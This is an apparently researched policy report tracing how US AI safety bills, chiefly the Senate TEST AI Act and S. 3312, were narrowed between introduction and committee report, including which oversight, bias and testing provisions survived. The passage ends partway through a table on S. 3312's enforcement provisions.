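# How AI safety bills narrow as they pass through US legislatures, and which oversight provisions survive

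## How a bill's text changes, and what "trustworthy AI" meant in US law before 2023

An AI safety bill is a proposed law that aims to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. The harm may come from a biased hiring tool, a hacked government system or a general-purpose model that helps someone build a weapon. Members of Congress and state legislatures have filed many such bills since 2023, some aimed at companies that develop AI and others at government bodies that use it. Sponsors and committees rewrote many of the bills that advanced, often narrowing them. The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2023* (2023), for example, began as a plan for testing "trustworthy" AI systems and left committee in late 2024 as a pilot program focused on the security of systems that federal agencies use.

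There are two main explanations for this narrowing. One is ordinary legislative bargaining, in which a sponsor trades away parts of a bill to get the consent of the many people it needs. The other is regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the rules that govern it away from the public interest and toward its own. Either could produce the same final text, so telling them apart requires knowing who can change a bill, at which stage, and whether each change must be attributed to a named person.

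### A bill's path through Congress

Only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill, though lawyers in each chamber's Legislative Counsel office usually help to draft it. The introduced text is the bill's wording on the day it is filed. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes what normally happens next. The Speaker of the House refers a bill to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it, while the Senate almost always picks the one committee that covers the bill's main subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can study. The chair decides which ones get a hearing, where witnesses testify, and which get a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it on. A bill can go to markup without a hearing, and committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority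 to vote yes.

Much of the bargaining therefore comes before the meeting. The chair may start from the bill as filed or from a new draft. A member may also offer a substitute (formally an amendment in the nature of a substitute), which replaces the bill's whole text. The committee can only recommend changes to the full chamber. Committees now often combine all the changes they have agreed on into a single substitute, which doesn't show which member asked for which change. The wording they send on is called the reported text.

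When a committee votes to send a bill to the full chamber, it has "ordered" the bill reported. The bill counts as reported only once the committee files it with the chamber, which can take months. It then goes on the calendar, a list of bills eligible for debate. Many bills are still on the calendar when the two-year Congress ends and unfinished bills lapse.

In the House, leaders of the majority party decide what comes to the floor. They bring up most bills under suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority to pass. Most other bills come up under a special rule, a set of terms that the House Rules Committee writes for that one bill. A bare majority in the Senate has no comparable way to force a vote. The Senate often acts by unanimous consent, so one senator's objection can hold up a bill. The alternative is cloture,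 a procedure for ending debate that usually takes 60 of the 100 senators and several days. Both chambers must then agree to identical text, and the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it.

Sponsors can avoid some of these obstacles by attaching their measures to bills that Congress enacts nearly every year, especially the defense authorization. An AI provision in such a must-pass bill does not need floor time or 60 votes of its own.

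### Where text can change without a recorded vote

Congress records individual members' votes on only some questions. On the rest, members call out aye or no together in a voice vote, or the presiding officer declares the matter agreed to because nobody objects. Committee reports, in which committees explain bills to their chambers, sometimes show how much these methods leave unrecorded.

One such report is the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *PREPARED for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), on a bill about how agencies buy and use AI. At the markup on July 31, 2024, Gary Peters, the committee's chairman and the bill's sponsor, offered a substitute that, among other changes, focused the bill more narrowly on high-risk uses. The committee adopted it by unanimous consent with eleven senators present. Those senators then voted 8 to 3 by roll call to report the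 bill. The record therefore shows each senator's position on the bill as a whole, but not their views on the narrowing. The committee filed its report on December 16, with only weeks of that Congress left.

A bill's text can also change later in the process without a separate vote on the change. The Rules Committee can write a special rule that replaces the reporting committee's text with new text when the House adopts the rule, so members vote only on the rule. A motion to suspend the rules can include amended text, so one vote both amends the bill and passes it. Senators can agree to an amendment and to final passage in a single unanimous consent request. If the two chambers have passed different versions, they may trade amendments until one side accepts, or they may appoint negotiators to write a conference report. Neither chamber can amend that report, so a provision the negotiators drop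 gets no separate vote.

### Reading a reported bill

A reported bill shows the old and new text together, as in the U.S. Senate print of the TEST AI Act. Its heading gives the stage ("Reported in Senate"), the calendar number (722) and two dates: October 30, 2023, when Senator Ben Ray Luján introduced the bill, and December 17, 2024, when Senator Maria Cantwell reported it "with an amendment". Below them is a bracketed instruction to strike everything after the enacting clause and insert the part in italics. The enacting clause is the formula that opens every bill, "Be it enacted by the Senate and House of Representatives", so this instruction always means that the amendment replaces the bill's entire text.

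In the typeset version, struck words have a line through them and new words are in italics. In the plain-text file, DELETED tags bracket each struck passage and the new text follows without tags, so a keyword search will also find words that the committee wanted to remove. The long title on the cover can mislead too. The TEST AI Act still has its 2023 long title, about "trustworthy" systems, although the substitute beneath it has a different focus. The reasons for changes appear in the committee report rather than the print, and Senate committees may report a bill without a written report.

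### Two state procedures

State legislatures follow broadly the same sequence, but California and New York each have a further step that matters for AI bills.

In California, the appropriations committee of each house moves bills above a cost threshold ($150,000 a year in the Assembly) to a suspense file. Twice a year, usually in May and August, the committee decides the whole file, often hundreds of bills, in one rapid hearing without testimony. The chair announces whether each bill passes, passes with amendments, or is held, which normally ends its progress. The exact wording of the amendments becomes public only afterwards. The file's official purpose is to control spending, but the committee can also use it to change policy, and seldom explains which it is doing.

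New York's governor can sign or veto an ordinary bill but cannot rewrite it. The legislature finishes most of its work in June but delivers many bills to the governor months later, which leaves time to negotiate under the threat of a veto. If the sponsors agree to changes, the governor signs the bill as it passed, and the legislature enacts the changes early in the next session as a separate bill. New Yorkers call this second bill a chapter amendment, because the state numbers each year's new laws as chapters. Any comparison of a New York bill's versions has to include the chapter amendment, since the signed text may be in force only briefly.

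### What counts as narrowing, and what counts as survival

A change narrows a bill if it reduces at least one of six things: the harms covered, the parties bound, the strength of the duty, the outside checking, the consequence of a breach, or the duration. The examples in the table are invented.

| Dimension | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Developers must test for bias, privacy breaches and physical danger | Developers must test for physical danger |
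| Parties bound | The duty applies to every company that sells an AI system | It applies to companies with over $1 billion in revenue |
| Strength of duty | An agency "shall" inspect each system before release | The agency "may" inspect systems |
| Outside checking | An independent auditor examines the company each year | The company certifies its own compliance |
| Consequence | A violation costs $1 million | A violation brings a warning letter |
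| Duration | The duty is permanent | The duty expires after five years |

One amendment can narrow a bill in one respect and widen it in another, for instance by exempting small companies and doubling the fine for large ones. A narrower bill doesn't necessarily protect people less, because an agency may be able to enforce a precise duty on five companies but not a vague one on five thousand.

Survival applies to individual provisions. A provision survives a stage if the next version of the bill keeps the duty, the party it binds and the consequence of breaking it. If only a lesser form remains, the provision counts as weakened, and if nothing remains, it counts as removed. Suppose a bill requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year or pay a fine. If a committee adds a five-year expiry date, the audit provision survives, even though the bill has narrowed in duration. If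 the committee drops the fine, the provision counts as weakened. A provision can survive every stage its bill reaches and still never bind anyone if the bill does not become law.

### How "trustworthy AI" entered federal law

The term "trustworthy" entered federal statute through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, before the sponsors of the TEST AI Act used it. The act began as a free-standing bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), on March 12 of that year. Congress enacted it as one division of the defense authorization for fiscal year 2021. Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021) traces the part on technical standards to that bill and to others from the same Congress. President Trump vetoed the defense bill for unrelated reasons,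 and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021, so the law dates from 2021 despite its name. Successful overrides are rare, and few free-standing AI bills would have been likely to get one.

One of the act's stated purposes is to lead the world in developing and using trustworthy AI "in the public and private sectors". The U.S. Code chapter containing that purpose, *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), defines eleven terms but not "trustworthy". Congress left that to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The act amended NIST's statute, in title 15 of the U.S. Code, to give the agency two years to work on a risk management framework for trustworthy AI. The framework had to establish common definitions for "aspects of trustworthiness", and Congress listed twelve: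 explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, security, robustness, fairness, bias, ethics, validation, verification and interpretability.

The framework also had to be voluntary, and it could not require anyone to use a particular technology product. The rest of the act follows the same approach. The president runs the initiative, the White House science office sets up a coordinating office, an interagency committee writes a strategic plan, and the Commerce Department appoints outside advisers. The advisers must consider, among other things, how government might oversee AI through regulation or other means, but they can only advise. The initiative expires after ten years.

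NIST released the framework on January 26, 2023, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still describes it as intended for voluntary use. The chapter on trustworthiness, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), reduces the statutory list to seven characteristics:

- Valid and reliable: objective evidence confirms that the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and it goes on performing as required.
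- Safe: under defined conditions, it does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected events, and its safeguards prevent unauthorized access and use.
- Accountable and transparent: people who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, which makes it possible to hold someone responsible for the results.
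- Explainable and interpretable: people can find out how the system reached a decision and what its output means in context.
- Privacy-enhanced: its design protects people's autonomy, identity and dignity, for example by limiting what others can observe or infer about them.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: its makers deal with discrimination, whether the bias comes from institutions, from data and computation, or from human judgment.

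NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics and warns that the characteristics can conflict with one another. For example, techniques that protect privacy may reduce accuracy where data are sparse. NIST gives a highly secure but unfair system as an example of an undesirable one. Cybersecurity falls under only one of the seven characteristics, so a bill that changes from testing trustworthiness to testing cybersecurity drops most of what NIST means by "trustworthiness".

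Because Congress delegated the definition of "trustworthy AI", the executive branch can revise it without a congressional vote. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), as the framework's web page now notes. A revised version is in preparation.

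Congress gave NIST specific power to set up testbeds, which are facilities for trying out AI systems under controlled conditions, on August 9, 2022, through the CHIPS and Science Act. The 2020 act had named testbeds among the ways to support AI research, but the section it added to NIST's statute did not mention them. Under the new subsection, NIST's director "may" establish testbeds for robust and trustworthy AI, including ones that examine why systems fail, malfunction or succumb to attack, so NIST was allowed but not required to build them. The TEST AI Act was a bill to rewrite this subsection.

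### Duties for agencies, and a bill for companies

Congress also wrote rules for how government agencies themselves use AI. The table lists the main federal AI measures from 2020 to 2022. Their dates and vehicles come from the statutes and from the chronology in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

| Measure | Became law | Vehicle | Who has duties or powers |
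|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Government Act of 2020 | December 27, 2020 | Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021 | White House budget office, procurement and personnel agencies, agencies generally |
| National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | January 1, 2021 | Defense authorization, fiscal 2021 | President, NIST, science agencies |
| NIST testbed power | August 9, 2022 | CHIPS and Science Act | NIST, at its discretion |
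| AI Training Act | October 17, 2022 | Its own bill | White House budget office |
| Advancing American AI Act | December 23, 2022 | Defense authorization, fiscal 2023 | Agencies, except intelligence agencies |

The last of these began as a free-standing Senate bill, which LegiList's *Advancing American AI Act* summarizes as a set of steps for specified federal agencies. As enacted, in a note to title 40 of the U.S. Code, it requires agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses for five years and to publish them as far as practicable. The Department of Homeland Security must write policies that consider privacy, civil rights and security against misuse. The budget office must find a way to ensure that AI contracts address the same concerns, and must start four pilot projects, each with a risk plan. The Defense Department need not keep an inventory, and the definition of an AI system excludes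 everyday commercial products such as word processors. The word "trustworthy" occurs only in a reference to Executive Order 13960, in which President Trump set principles for government AI in December 2020.

The act sets no penalty for an agency that ignores it, and compliance has been inconsistent. GAO found in December 2023 that agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, and that some entries were incomplete or inaccurate. The budget office had still not issued the guidance on buying and using AI that the AI in Government Act required by September 2021. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, which had carried out four by July 2025.

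Defense bills were therefore a common way to pass AI law, but not the only one. The AI Training Act, which provides for teaching federal purchasing staff about AI, passed as a separate bill. The bill tracker FastDemocracy's *AI Training Act* page records a House vote of 393 to 29 under suspension of the rules. None of the five measures puts a direct duty on a private AI developer. They affect companies mainly through the terms of contracts the companies choose to sign with agencies.

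In April 2019, Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection regulator, to write rules for data brokers and for companies that had more than $50 million in annual revenue or held personal information on more than a million people or devices. They would have had to assess their high-risk automated decision systems for accuracy, fairness, bias, discrimination, privacy and security, and address the problems they found. The commission could have treated a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice, and state attorneys general could have sued. The bill's assessment criteria overlap heavily with the list Congress later gave NIST, but the bill would have backed them with a regulator and legal consequences.

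The sponsors introduced a longer version in February 2022, with reports to the commission and a public repository of information about the systems, and tried again in September 2023. The bills went to the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and neither committee marked them up. This is weak evidence that legislators objected to binding companies in particular, since most bills stall at the same point and these also would have required new rules and new enforcement. Comparing texts can't show which provisions a committee would have kept, because a bill that gets no markup has no reported text.

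## The TEST AI Act, 2023 to 2025: from trustworthy AI to the cybersecurity of agency systems

Unlike the Algorithmic Accountability Act, the TEST AI Act (S. 3162) got a markup, so its introduced and reported texts can be compared. Both texts assigned duties to NIST and the Department of Energy, which owns 17 national laboratories and some of the world's fastest computers, and none to companies. The markup therefore changed which AI systems the government would test, for which problems, and for how long.

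### What the 2023 text ordered

Senator Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced the bill with fellow Democrat Dick Durbin and three Republicans, John Thune, Marsha Blackburn and Jim Risch. His office's one-page summary, *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act* (2023), lists the risks the bill was meant to address: inaccurate or biased data and models, attacks such as poisoning training data, malicious use, and leaks of sensitive or classified data. One stated aim was to make "commercial and federal AI systems" more reliable and trustworthy.

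The main clause of the October 2023 U.S. Senate text would have turned NIST's existing power to build testbeds into a duty: its director "shall" establish testbeds to support the development and testing of trustworthy AI systems. These had to include testbeds that support the development of "guardrails", a term the bill left undefined, and that examine the risk of people misusing AI. The work also had to include evaluating the conditions that may lead to "failure in, malfunction of, or attacks on" AI systems, so the text covered ordinary errors as well as hacking.

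Another clause required the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, to sign a memorandum of understanding with the Department of Energy. The memorandum had to give NIST and other federal agencies the access they needed to Energy's staff, facilities and research programs. The bill's listed purposes for that access included improving AI methods for agencies that build or test AI for their own use, and for agencies that oversee commercial uses of AI. They also included preventing misuse, "particularly in but not limited to" the spread of weapons of mass destruction; assessing the risks of misuse every year; and supporting federal oversight of AI systems.

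The 2023 bill mentioned the yearly assessments only as one purpose of the access, and it did not name an official who had to carry them out or receive the results. It also had no deadlines, penalties or funding, and did not require companies to hand over models for testing.

### What changed by December 2024

The table compares the introduced text with the Senate text that Cantwell reported on December 17, 2024. The last column classifies each change by the six dimensions of narrowing.

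| Subject | October 2023 | December 2024 | Dimension and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main order | Establish testbeds for trustworthy AI | Run a pilot on whether testbeds are feasible and advisable, and establish at least one | Strength of duty: weaker, but with a one-year deadline |
| Problems to examine | Misuse, failure, malfunction and attacks | Chiefly cyber, data and network vulnerabilities that endanger critical infrastructure or national security | Harms covered: fewer |
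| Systems to examine | AI systems in general | Primarily systems that federal agencies use or are evaluating for use | Harms covered: fewer |
| Yearly misuse assessments | One purpose of the memorandum | None | Harms covered: fewer |
| Federal oversight of AI, including commercial uses | One purpose of the memorandum | None | Outside checking: less |
| Access to Energy's resources | NIST and other agencies | NIST | Outside checking: less |
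| Officials in charge | NIST's director, in coordination with Energy | NIST's director and the energy secretary, jointly | Parties bound: slightly more |
| Penalty | None | None | Consequence: unchanged |
| Duration | Permanent | Seven years from enactment | Duration: shorter |
| NIST's existing testbed subsection | Rewritten as a duty | Repealed | Duration: shorter |

The new main requirement is weaker than the old one but stronger than the law in force. It calls for an assessment of the "feasibility and advisability" of testbeds, but the next subsection requires the two agencies to establish at least one, so they could not have complied with a written study alone.

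The range of harms covered shrank more. The 2024 text calls for testbeds that support standards for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, but only cyber, data or network vulnerabilities that someone could exploit in a way that creates a substantial risk to critical infrastructure or national security. The bill defines national security as protection "from foreign aggression" and adds that the term does not otherwise include "the protection of the general welfare". That wording would stop an agency from treating widespread job discrimination, for example, as a national security problem. Critical infrastructure is a wider category. The bill borrows a 2001 definition that covers systems so vital that their loss would badly damage security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

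For example, a user might get a model's help designing a biological weapon just by typing a request, without breaking into anything. The 2023 text singled out this kind of misuse. The 2024 text still mentions weapons of mass destruction, but as an example of what could follow when someone exploits a vulnerability. NIST might have classed a trick that gets around a model's safeguards as a vulnerability, but it would have had more trouble applying the term to a model that had no safeguards.

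The 2024 text kept some testing for ordinary failure. One purpose of the new memorandum is to improve the "reliability, functionality, performance, and security" of the AI systems that agencies use. The words "including" and "primary focus" also leave NIST free to test other things. The text therefore permits a good deal of testing that it does not require, but an agency with a limited budget is likely to start with the required tests.

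The 2023 bill required the memorandum to help agencies use testing and evaluation resources "to support Federal oversight of artificial intelligence systems". In the 2024 bill, the purpose of those resources was instead "to support Federal agency adoption and use" of those systems. An agency that investigates companies could have drawn on the testbeds under the earlier wording, whereas the later wording supports agencies that buy and use AI themselves.

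The bill would have permanently repealed the subsection that now lets NIST build testbeds, but its pilot was temporary. If the bill had become law on January 1, 2025, the pilot could have started as late as January 1, 2026, and would have ended on January 1, 2032. From then on, NIST would have had neither the pilot nor the subsection unless Congress acted again. Other parts of the same section of the U.S. Code would have stayed, such as support for institutes that work on measurement science and guidelines for trustworthy AI.

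The new text also added definitions of red-teaming and blue-teaming. It defined red-teaming as structured adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system go wrong, and blue-teaming as checking a system for weaknesses and offering fixes to organizations that need an independent review of its security. It also required NIST and Energy to agree on metrics within a year of the pilot's start, and to evaluate the program and send Congress the findings within three years of the start and annually after that. These requirements would have made it easier to see whether the program worked, which the 2023 text gave Congress no way to learn. However, the agencies would have evaluated their own program, and the metrics had to measure progress toward the purposes of the new memorandum, none of which mentions bias or privacy.

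By this report's test for survival, the bill's requirement to build testbeds was weakened, and its provisions on guardrails, yearly misuse assessments and commercial oversight were removed. The partnership with the Energy Department and the option of a classified testbed survived.

### A hiring model that fails without an attack

An invented case shows what the two texts would have meant in practice. A company sells a model that scores job applications from 0 to 100. It trained the model on records of past hires, few of whom had taken a career break. The model gives low scores to applicants who have taken one, many of whom are mothers returning to work. Nobody has hacked the model or tampered with its data.

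Suppose first that a chain of clothing stores uses it. Under the 2023 text, NIST could have tested the model as part of its work on trustworthy AI, which in NIST's framework includes validity and the management of harmful bias. Testers might have submitted pairs of applications identical except for a two-year break and compared the scores. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, could have sought access to the Energy Department's resources because it oversees commercial uses. But the bill would not have required the vendor to supply the model or anyone to fix it.

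Under the 2024 text, the clothing chain's model falls outside the primary focus because no federal agency uses it. It also falls outside the instruction on vulnerabilities, since there is no attack and no threat to infrastructure or national security. NIST could have tested the model anyway, but nothing in the bill called for it.

Now suppose that a federal agency uses the model to hire accountants. That use falls within the primary focus of the 2024 text, and the language on reliability and performance gives NIST a reason to check whether high scorers turn out to be good accountants. The check would expose the problem only if testers reported results separately for applicants with career breaks, which the 2024 text does not tell them to do. If those applicants are 5% of the total, a model can misjudge most of them and still look accurate on average.

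If an outsider poisoned the training data so that the model favored certain applicants, the flaw would be a data vulnerability, but it would qualify only if it also created a substantial risk to critical infrastructure or national security. Such a flaw might qualify in hiring for the control room of a federal dam, but not in hiring for a clothing store.

### Research security grows from one sentence to half the text

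Luján had prepared the narrower text before the committee's markup of July 31, 2024, as a substitute on behalf of himself and Thune, then the second-ranking Republican in the Senate. The committee posted this draft, the U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2024* (2024), for the markup. It already has the pilot, the focus on agency systems, the definition of national security, the expiry date and the repeal, and it matches the reported text except on research security.

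On research security, the substitute has one sentence, which requires the program to follow rules that Congress enacted in 2022. The reported text replaces that sentence with provisions that take up about half of the new bill. They direct the Energy Department's head of counterintelligence to write a policy on the risks from national laboratory visitors from certain countries, and to advise the laboratories about risky visitors. Every quarter, the energy secretary must tell Congress how many such visitors the laboratories admitted and how often a laboratory acted against the advice. The provisions apply across the laboratories, whether or not a visitor has any connection to AI.

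The wording suggests that these provisions were copied from another bill. The clause on quarterly reports counts the advice given under "subsection (e)", but subsection (e) of the TEST AI Act covers the memorandum between Commerce and Energy. Congress had been considering similar measures for some time. Four months before Luján introduced the TEST AI Act, *DOE Research Security Provisions on Table for Intelligence Policy Bill* (Ambrose, 2023) described a Senate Intelligence Committee plan to screen laboratory visitors.

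Congress enacted a very similar version of the provisions in the defense authorization for fiscal year 2025. That version, section 6432 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea where the TEST AI Act refers to an intelligence report. It became law on December 23, 2024 (Counsel Stack, *Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence*), six days after Cantwell reported the TEST AI Act. A Department of Energy order now serves as the department's policy on the risk from such visitors. The rest of S. 3162 lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. So the only part of the reported text with a counterpart in that year's defense law was unrelated to testing AI, and the counterpart came from a different bill.

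### What the record shows about motives

The sponsor put his own name on the narrower text, together with a senior Republican. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) lists the bill among 24, on subjects from sea turtles to music tourism, that the committee then approved together by voice vote, so no senator had to take a recorded position on dropping trustworthiness or commercial oversight.

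The reasons are harder to establish, because the committee never published any. The official entry for December 17, 2024, as given in The Lobby News' *TEST AI Act of 2024*, ends "Without written report". LegiList has the same entry for another AI bill that the committee reported a day later, so the omission doesn't suggest that the committee was hiding something about this bill in particular. Still, the lack of a report makes S. 3162 weaker evidence than the PREPARED for AI Act, whose written report describes that bill's narrowing. The CongressDocket entry for S. 3162 has no summary from the Congressional Research Service either. Even specialists had trouble following the change. Two days after the markup, the law firm DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024) still described S. 3162 as a bill on testbeds for trustworthy AI, and noted that the texts it linked to left out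 the markup's amendments.

At least four explanations fit the text. One is that the sponsors were trying to satisfy Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican. At the markup, Cruz called for "incremental and targeted" AI legislation, according to Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024). He also tried unsuccessfully to limit another bill to high-impact uses such as critical infrastructure and national security, the two categories in the TEST AI substitute. This overlap supports the explanation, but Luján and Thune could have chosen those categories for their own reasons. If they were trying to win Cruz over, they may not have succeeded. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024) reported that he would oppose the AI bills from the markup unless senators amended them before they reached the floor.

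The sponsors may also have been avoiding duplication. A larger bill at the same markup provided for AI testbeds with the national laboratories. Luján was among its sponsors, and he may have been content to leave the broader work to that bill. Cost is a third possible reason, since a pilot for agency systems should be cheaper than permanent testbeds for AI in general.

The fourth is pressure from industry. AI companies had no duties under either text, so they had less reason to fight this bill than one that regulated them. They still had some stake in it, because tests done to support oversight of commercial uses could later have helped regulators bring cases. No document in the bill's public history shows a company asking for the change, but this is weak evidence against industry influence because companies usually make such requests in private. Lobbying disclosures would help only a little,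 because they list the bills an organization lobbied on but not its position or the wording it wanted.

The sponsors, Luján, Durbin, Blackburn and Risch, all represent states with national laboratories, and by 2025 they were leading the Senate National Labs Caucus together. This may help explain why the Energy Department kept a role in every version of the bill while much else changed.

### The 2025 version

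Luján introduced a new TEST AI Act, S. 1633, on May 7, 2025, with Blackburn, Durbin, Risch and Peter Welch, a Democrat who had joined the earlier bill after its introduction. Thune, by then the majority leader, did not sponsor it.

The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025) keeps the pilot and the focus on agencies but changes the goal. The pilot would assess whether testbeds are a feasible and advisable way to develop measurement standards, or agreed methods for evaluating AI systems that agencies use. A working group of up to ten people would first write a public strategy, which would have to identify standards for reliability, performance, capability, interpretability, security, privacy, data bias, and the limits within which a system is suitable for use.

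This brings back much of what NIST means by trustworthiness, although the bill does not use the word. It names interpretability and privacy, but "data bias" covers only one of the sources of harmful bias that NIST identifies. Safety and accountability are not on the list, but the working group could add them. For the agency that hires accountants, the strategy would now have to address bias in the model's training data. The clothing chain's use of the same model would remain outside the pilot, and the bill does not restore support for federal oversight of commercial uses.

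The bill no longer includes the 2024 text's definitions of red-teaming and blue-teaming, its limits tied to critical infrastructure and national security, its provisions on laboratory visitors, its expiry date or its repeal. Without the expiry date and the repeal, NIST would keep its existing power to build testbeds whatever happened to the pilot. The bill also replaces the required annual evaluations with one report to Congress, which NIST would send within 180 days of completing the first testbed demonstration and which would include recommendations for further legislation.

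The schedule is tight. The two departments would have 180 days to sign their memorandum, Commerce would have another 90 to set up the working group, and the group would have a year to write the strategy. If each used all its time, NIST would have about three months to develop the testbeds before the bill's two-year deadline. The government members would choose people from the private sector and universities to join the working group, and the bill excludes only citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Companies that sell AI to agencies could therefore help decide how the government measures their products. They know the technology well, which is a reason to include them, but the bill has no rule on conflicts of interest.

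The sponsors presented the focus on agencies as a first step. *Durbin, Luján Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Improve AI Testing* (2025), from Senator Durbin's office, describes the bill as groundwork for broader national standards and as a way to put existing cooperation between NIST and the Energy Department into law. Senator Risch's office (2025) used almost the same language, including the aim that agencies' AI systems be "trustworthy, secure, and objective". Two Republicans were willing to sponsor a bill that mentions privacy and bias, which counts against the idea that Republicans as a group had insisted on removing those subjects in 2024. Their sponsorship is weaker evidence of what a committee would accept, because sponsors choose the wording of the bills they introduce.

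The committee has shown no sign of taking up S. 1633. CongressDocket's *TEST AI Act of 2025* listed no action after the day of introduction as of June 2026, and PolicyRisk's *TEST AI Act of 2025* still listed the bill as "Introduced" in July. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress enacts it before then.

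## The other Senate AI bills of July 2024: what committees kept, cut and added

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the TEST AI Act on July 31, 2024, and Senate committees approved three broader AI bills the same day. S. 3312 would have put duties on private companies. S. 4178 would have given a basis in law to the AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST that was writing voluntary guidelines and tests for advanced models. S. 4495, from the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, would have governed how agencies buy and use AI. If the TEST AI Act was typical, these bills would have lost their provisions on bias and ordinary failure and kept those on security. S. 4178 largely fits that pattern, but the other two changed in more complicated ways.

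### S. 3312: fewer systems covered, stronger enforcement

Senator Thune introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act in November 2023 with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and six other senators. The eight sponsors were evenly split between the parties. Bill Sponsor's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024), an online copy of the reported bill, contains both the 2023 text and the committee's substitute.

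Both texts put most duties on deployers, the companies that operate an AI system for themselves or others, and fewer on the developers that build it. They single out two groups of systems. High-impact systems help decide whether someone gets housing, a job, credit, education, health care or insurance. Critical-impact systems identify people from biometric data without their consent, help run critical infrastructure, or inform decisions in criminal justice.

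The substitute kept the bill's three main duties. Deployers of high-impact systems must send the Commerce Department a transparency report before deployment and every year afterwards. Deployers of critical-impact systems must assess the risks at least 30 days before release and at least every two years after that, and report on each assessment to the department. The department must write testing standards for critical-impact systems, and companies must certify that they meet them.

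None of these provisions required companies to get a license. Even the 2023 text said that the commerce secretary "may not prohibit" a company from releasing a critical-impact system because of what its risk assessment showed. The timetable would also have made such a power hard to use, because companies had 90 days after finishing an assessment to report on it. A company that finished on June 1 could release its system on July 1 and send the report on August 30. The sponsors had already ruled out government approval before release when they filed the bill, so comparing the two texts can't show whether they once considered it.

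The substitute covers a narrower range of critical infrastructure. The 2023 text used the broad 2001 definition that also appears in the TEST AI Act, and added infrastructure in space. The substitute covers only components that help manage transportation, energy, electricity, communications, manufacturing, or water and hazardous materials, and only where the homeland security secretary has determined that the infrastructure is critical. Hospitals and payment networks could have met the earlier definition but are not on the new list.

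Another change excuses companies that already answer to a different regulator. The 2023 text required the commerce secretary to find and remove overlaps between the transparency reports and other agencies' requirements. Under the substitute, the secretary must "deem" a company compliant with the section on transparency reports if it manages risk according to any applicable federal rules or supervisory guidance. A bank that follows its regulator's guidance on risk management might therefore never have to file a report about its lending model. The clause does not require the other agency's rules to be as strict or to mention AI.

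The substitute also changes what companies must tell the government about bias. In the 2023 text, a risk assessment had to explain how the company builds the characteristics of trustworthy AI into its work. The list of characteristics closely follows NIST's and ends with "fair with harmful bias managed". The substitute replaces that item with protecting constitutional rights and complying with federal law, and keeps the rest. This matters when bias is harmful but legal. Suppose a utility uses AI to decide which neighborhoods get their power back first after a storm, and the model consistently puts rural areas last because it has little data on them. NIST would probably call that harmful bias, but the utility may not have broken any federal law.

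This loss is smaller than the one in the TEST AI Act, whose reported text dropped the concept of trustworthiness entirely. The substitute for S. 3312 also adds the revised list to the transparency reports, so more companies would have had to explain how they handle reliability, privacy and the other remaining characteristics. But those reports no longer include a separate entry for the tests a company ran before deployment.

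Several definitions became wider. The 2023 text counted a risk as significant only if it combined severity, intensity, high probability and long duration. An AI error in rail signaling that might cause one fatal crash would not have counted, because it would be severe but neither likely nor long-lasting. It could count under the substitute, which requires only severity, intensity, long duration or a high probability of substantial harm. The substitute also adds government services to the decisions that make a system high-impact. The 2023 text covered only systems developed for such decisions, but the substitute also covers systems that a company deploys for them, which could include a general-purpose chatbot that an employer uses to reject applicants.

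In the 2023 text, a high-impact system had to pose a significant risk to safety or to constitutional rights. The Constitution mostly restrains governments, so the rights test fits a private employer poorly. The substitute adds rights under federal law, including protection from job discrimination, but a system must now violate those rights to meet the test, rather than only pose a significant risk to them.

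With that change, the substitute could cover the clothing chain's hiring model, which gives low scores to people with career breaks, because federal law can treat a neutral-looking practice as discrimination if it disadvantages women without a good business reason. The 2023 text probably did not cover the model. But a company that filed a transparency report on these grounds would come close to admitting that its system broke the law, so many companies would probably decide that the duty did not apply to them.

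A separate duty to tell users about AI-generated content changed in a similar way. The 2023 text applied it to almost any public website or app, including search engines, but exempted smaller operators. The substitute applies it only to platforms that mainly host users' own content, such as social networks, and does not exempt smaller ones.

The enforcement provisions, section 208 in both texts, mostly became stronger.

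| Subject | 2023 text | 2024 substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Whose violations the secretary must act on | Deployers of high-impact and critical-impact systems | The same deployers, and developers of critical-impact systems |
| Maximum fine | $300,000, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more | $300,000, or twice the value of the AI product if that is more |
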